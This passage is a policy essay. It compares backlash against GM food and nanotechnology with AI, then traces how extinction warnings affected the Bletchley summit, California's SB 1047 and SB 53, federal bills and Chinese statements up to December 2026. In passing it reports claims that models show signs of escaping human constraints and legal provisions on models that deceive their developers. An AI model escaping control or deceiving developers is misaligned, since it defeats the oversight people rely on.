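The two technologies differ more clearly in the organised opposition they faced. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of soya outside Downing Street, and consumer groups, chefs, organic farmers and national newspapers also campaigned against GM food. Some of these opponents could gain from the fear. Organic farmers sold an alternative, the frozen food chain Iceland could advertise that its own products were free of GM ingredients, and the *Mail* and the *Express* wanted readers. Critics of nanotechnology had no comparable allies, because hardly anyone sold alternatives to products such as stain-resistant trousers. Campaigners against GM food could also appeal to people's values. Rowe and Watermeyer report in a review of research that people who value naturalness tend to see more risk and less benefit in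 GM food.

Trade interests help to explain governments' actions but not shoppers' feelings. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which brought the WTO case, grew 80% of the world's GM crops, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). European farmers grew very few, so stopping approvals mostly hurt foreigners. With nanotechnology, the United States, Europe and Japan all funded research and hoped to sell the results. But the GM moratorium also hurt some Europeans, including the British company that had developed the tomato for the paste, so trade can't be the whole explanation.

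Early engagement can only prevent a dispute about the questions it covers. At Asilomar, more than twenty years before the British controversy over genetically modified food, biologists discussed whether genetically engineered microbes might escape from laboratories. British shoppers wanted to know who had decided what went into their food, and why nobody had asked them. Scientists tend to credit early engagement for the lack of fear about nanotechnology, and the Royal Society's 2004 report, which considered ethics and regulation as well as laboratory safety, probably did help. But most of the public had never heard of nanotechnology and would hardly have noticed the report.

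Another difference, which may matter as much as the others, is that grey goo had nothing to do with the nanotechnology in the shops. A reader of *Prey* could not see an early version of the swarm in a tube of sunscreen, whereas "Frankenstein food" referred to something already in the kitchen cupboard. Nanotechnology also lacked what Scheufele called a "catalytic moment", an event that would have drawn the public's attention, so regulators could act quietly. In 2009 the EU adopted a rule requiring cosmetics to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists, the kind of label that people had demanded for GM food, and few shoppers noticed.

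### AI in 2026

AI meets most of the conditions that GM food met, with one large exception.

| Condition | GM food in Britain, 1999 | Nanotechnology, 2000s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exposure that is hard to refuse | Yes | No | Partly |
| Visible personal benefit | Little | Some | Yes, for many users |
| Earlier loss of trust | Yes, over BSE | Little | Yes, in technology companies |
| Organised opponents | Yes, with newspapers and shops | Few | Yes, but divided |
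| Trade reasons to restrict it | Yes, in Europe | Few | Mixed |
| Early engagement by scientists | Yes, on laboratory safety | Yes | Yes, but in open disagreement |
| An event that drew attention | The letter supporting Pusztai | None | The Hugging Face break-in |

The exception is benefit, because people who use AI every week already know what it is for. If Gaskell and colleagues are right, many of them will tolerate a good deal of risk. Hostile coverage could still lower the perceived benefits, as it did with GM food, but it is harder to talk people out of a benefit they experience regularly than one they have only heard about.

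People can choose whether to open a chatbot, but, as with the unlabelled soya, they often can't choose whether an employer's software screens their job application or whether a company builds a data centre nearby. The British case suggests that a backlash against AI would start with screening software or data centres sooner than with superintelligence, and the local disputes over data centres are consistent with this.

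Trade creates reasons both for and against restricting AI. American leaders fear that restrictions would help China. European countries import most of the leading systems from American companies, much as they would have imported genetically modified soya, but European businesses use AI and would share the cost of doing without it.

People can also connect the apocalyptic story to AI more easily than they could to nanotechnology. Drexler's machines didn't exist, whereas the companies that warn about superintelligence sell the systems they expect to lead to it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, people could see a connection between a product they used and the disaster they had heard about, which they never could with nanotechnology products such as sunscreen.

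## Have these framings changed AI law?

Since 2023, ministers and legislators have quoted warnings of human extinction in speeches, committee reports and bills. This doesn't prove that the warnings changed the law. A government may quote a warning to justify something it had already decided to do, and a legislator who fears extinction may still lose the vote. An apocalyptic or salvation framing probably influenced a decision if the evidence meets four conditions:

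1. The language appears in the official record.
2. Officials give it as a reason for what they did.
3. The decision came after the framing became prominent.
4. Rival causes, such as incidents, lobbying and competition with China, explain the decision less well.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because governments seldom have only one motive for regulating AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, so Europe would almost certainly have had an AI law without the warnings of 2023. The Act prohibits some uses of AI and closely supervises "high-risk" ones, as *Understanding support for AI regulation* describes. Negotiators later added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the 2023 warnings may have helped bring about that addition.

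### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Six days later the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which all three executives had signed.

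On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that dozens of experts had just compared the danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. A week before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that when so many developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act".

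The language is in the record, and Sunak gave it as a reason for acting. But before the statement appeared, he had already discussed existential risk at the May meeting and committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. The people he met with later signed the statement. The May meeting therefore weakens the case that the statement caused the summit more than it weakens the case that the framing did.

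The government also had commercial motives. In the same press release, officials said that AI contributed £3.7 billion to the British economy and that leaving the EU let Britain act faster. These motives explain why Sunak would want to host an AI summit, but they explain less well why he made it about safety when growth would have been an easier subject.

The warnings led to much less law than one might expect. Sunak announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand, and told listeners not to lose sleep over extinction. In the same speech, he said AI could help achieve nuclear fusion, solve world hunger and develop vaccines for cancer, and he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. The hopeful framing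 attracted more spending than the fearful one, though safety researchers can use a supercomputer too.

At the AI Safety Summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not mention extinction or require anyone to pass a law. Getting the United States and China to agree on even this much was an achievement, although the agreement did not require either country to change anything.

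Sunak had promised the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is a clearer case than the summit of attention to one risk displacing attention to another. But the government justified the change by citing crime and national security, so talk of extinction was probably not the main cause.

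### California turns extinction into dollars

California came closer to turning the warnings into law. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. KQED describes the fund as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from AI company employees, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee repeated the phrase in its own assessment and called the bill a strong framework for oversight given that danger.

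Supporters were more cautious when they spoke to the public. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told KQED that people didn't have to find *Terminator* scenarios plausible to support the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as protection against cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime in its press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

The drafters also had to turn extinction into a legal standard a court could apply, so they defined the harm by casualties and dollars. The table compares two versions of SB 1047 with SB 53, the law California eventually adopted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the March version of SB 1047, and the text of SB 53 appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws.

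| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Certify the model as safe or adopt safeguards; no training if an unreasonable risk remains | Written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down | Nothing specific |
| Before release | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Same, plus an outside auditor's certificate from 2028 | Publish a summary of the company's own risk assessments |
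| Harm covered | Mass casualties from weapons, or $500 million in damage | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that this could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

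Newsom's objection about computing power can't fully explain his veto of SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it also leaves out small, specialised models. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have required companies to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their plans and report incidents.

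Lobbying explains much of this change. Tech Policy Press reports that industry groups fought SB 1047 and that prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, shared their concerns. Fortune (2024) reports that before the veto, Wiener had already dropped a proposed state regulator and replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one.

Legislators also scaled back SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that met opponents' concerns, including removing independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Some companies still objected. GovTech names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents and reports that the technology industry put millions of dollars into funds for political candidates friendly to it.

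The evidence had also changed. Experts had written a report on frontier AI for Newsom, and in SB 53's findings the legislature credits that report and points to advances in AI models' capabilities. The findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction. The legislature no longer listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of the bill.

The warnings were probably important in getting a bill on catastrophic risk before the legislature. When SB 53 reached Newsom's desk, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that California would become the first US state to regulate such risks. But lobbying explains more about what the law requires than the warnings do. Supporters succeeded after toning down the apocalyptic language, but they also gave up most of the prohibitions, so it's hard to know how much the change in language helped.

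One clause of SB 53 applies to the framings themselves. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Legislators were presumably worried about false reassurance, but a company that exaggerated a danger to impress investors could in principle break the same rule.

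### Vance in Paris and the fight over state laws

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules may mainly benefit that company. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's joint statement.

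Vance promised a new industrial revolution with good jobs, which is too modest to count as a salvation framing as defined here. His speech is better evidence of a backlash against apocalyptic warnings, since he contrasted his own position with them. His suspicion of companies that ask for rules is close to the argument, more common among left-wing critics, that companies use warnings of doom as a sales pitch. So a chief executive who warns about AI and asks for regulation can give politicians a reason to reject it. But Vance also wanted to stay ahead of China and protect American companies from European rules, and he would probably have opposed those rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

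In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes a letter to Wiener in which OpenAI had already made the patchwork argument against SB 1047.

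In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, but not because senators feared extinction. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final push against it, talked about children and about musicians, whose voices a Tennessee law protects from AI imitation.

In December 2025 President Trump instead issued the executive order in which he asked officials for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and later that month New York's governor signed a law on frontier models that resembles SB 53.

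### Where things stand in December 2026

In September 2026, the same month AI company insiders warned of extinction, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward several strong proposals, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) criticises a fourth, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

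| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development |

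The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, compared with the six months in Dario Amodei's warning.

In a speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, Newsweek reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). A senator can't legally declare an emergency, so the phrase was only a framing. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

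Anthropic, whose chief executive has given some of the best-known warnings, has proposed milder rules. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Critics who think company warnings are self-interested could cite this bill, but a company can sincerely fear both a catastrophe and clumsy regulation.

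Apocalyptic language has also appeared in China's official press. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

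China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and new safety standards in the same month, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The government had put an AI law on its agenda in 2023, so the essay almost certainly didn't start that process. The essay may matter more in Washington, where opponents of regulation argue that China would race ahead if America slowed down. That argument is weaker if Chinese leaders share the fear, though one essay doesn't commit them to anything.

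It is too early to say whether the September warnings led to the American bills. The July break-in at Hugging Face could have prompted them instead, and Senator Sanders had long distrusted large technology companies before he introduced his bill.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how officials' views have changed. The researchers surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release.

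| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support for regulation in general jumped, but support for specific policies did not change significantly. The officials seem to have become keener on regulation without agreeing on what it should contain. Their expectations about particular effects, such as those on jobs or democracy, did not change significantly either, but they became gloomier about the long run. The share who thought AI would be bad for the United States overall between now and 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

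Hatz and colleagues may have missed some changes, partly because each official saw only five of the fifteen policies. They also counted "don't know" answers about AI's effects as neutral. When they instead estimated how the officials who gave those answers would have responded, the fall in expected benefits became statistically significant.

The 2023 survey overlapped with the extinction statement, but ChatGPT is the more obvious cause of the change, and the survey can't separate the two. Hatz and colleagues did include a small experiment in which some officials first read that children born today might still be alive in 2100. This made no clear difference to whether they expected AI to be good or bad for the country. The reminder was a gentle one, though, with no mention of disaster, so a real warning might have had more effect. (The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential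 risk, paid for the data collection.)

### Why majorities haven't produced a federal law

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries had to choose between two imaginary proposals at a time. The proposals differed in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

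Proposals that promoted safety won about 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for those that promoted innovation. People also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as strong. Americans also favored safety and government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The study concludes that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, fits public preferences least well.

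A preference of 56 to 44 is much narrower than the majorities in polls, which seldom ask people to give anything up. Politicians may feel even less pressure than these figures suggest. In the same study, people with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others, and most members of Congress come from this group.

AI's low priority among voters is probably a bigger obstacle. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, while companies that dislike a bill can pay lobbyists to work on it full-time. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but that a lack of consensus made major legislation unlikely. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14 of them.

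Disagreement over state laws also makes a federal law harder to pass. Many companies want one mainly if it overrides the states, while many supporters of strong rules will accept one only if it doesn't. Each side can block the other because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. When Newsom signed SB 53, he said that California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards", according to MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025). SB 53 may have pushed companies to support national standards, since they now have more to gain from a federal law, but it hasn't yet led to one.

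Congress can act on AI when the harm is concrete. The Take It Down Act, which it passed by a huge majority in 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. The victims were identifiable, many of them teenage girls, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the practice.

### Does doom change the kind of rule?

People who take the apocalyptic story literally have reason to want a different kind of rule, one that controls AI in advance through a licence, a pause or a ban. Much of the law deals with harm after it happens. A company that sells a dangerous car, for example, has to pay damages, and the prospect of paying makes it more careful. That threat would not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

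The MONITOR Act and the Sanders bill follow this reasoning. So did the March version of SB 1047, under which developers would have had to judge whether a model was safe before training it. The survey by Bullock and colleagues is weakly consistent with this reasoning, since perceived risk was linked slightly more closely to support for bans than to support for a slowdown.

Governments have also restricted AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month over privacy. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour. China requires a security assessment before companies can offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, largely to control the chatbots' output.

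These rules restrict what companies may do with AI or offer to the public. People who fear superintelligence want to restrict building it, because they think it could be dangerous even before anyone uses it. No country seems to have adopted such a pause or ban. So far, apocalyptic framing seems to have changed what campaigners ask for much more than what legislatures pass. Nobody has tested whether it also changes what the public asks for, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* did not offer participants a licence, a pause or a ban as options.

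### Bad law or needed attention?

People who think doom framings lead to bad law can point to how hard it is to regulate something that doesn't exist yet. Legislators have to guess which features will make a system dangerous, and they usually settle on a crude measure such as computing power. If they set the threshold too low, they may outlaw useful products, which is Reason's complaint about the "precursor" traits in the Sanders bill. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

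Legislators normally weigh the burden of a rule against the harm it prevents. If that harm is the loss of humanity's whole future, even a tiny reduction in the risk seems to justify almost any burden, so legislators can no longer use this comparison to decide how much regulation is enough.

One argument for the warnings is that governments are often slow to deal with harms that haven't happened yet. Newsom accepted this point even as he vetoed SB 1047. Without the warnings, Britain might not have had a public body able to test advanced models by the end of 2023, and California might not have required companies to report serious incidents. Both measures are modest and would be useful even if extinction were impossible.

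So far the second case is stronger, because the sweeping laws that critics fear have not passed. The laws that passed may be too narrow. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, which covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, but not during tests designed to provoke deception, and only if the deception clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. The June version of SB 1047 would have covered any model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Legislators narrowed the definition without knowing what the first big incident would look like, so California's reporting system may not capture the kind of near miss that frightened people most.
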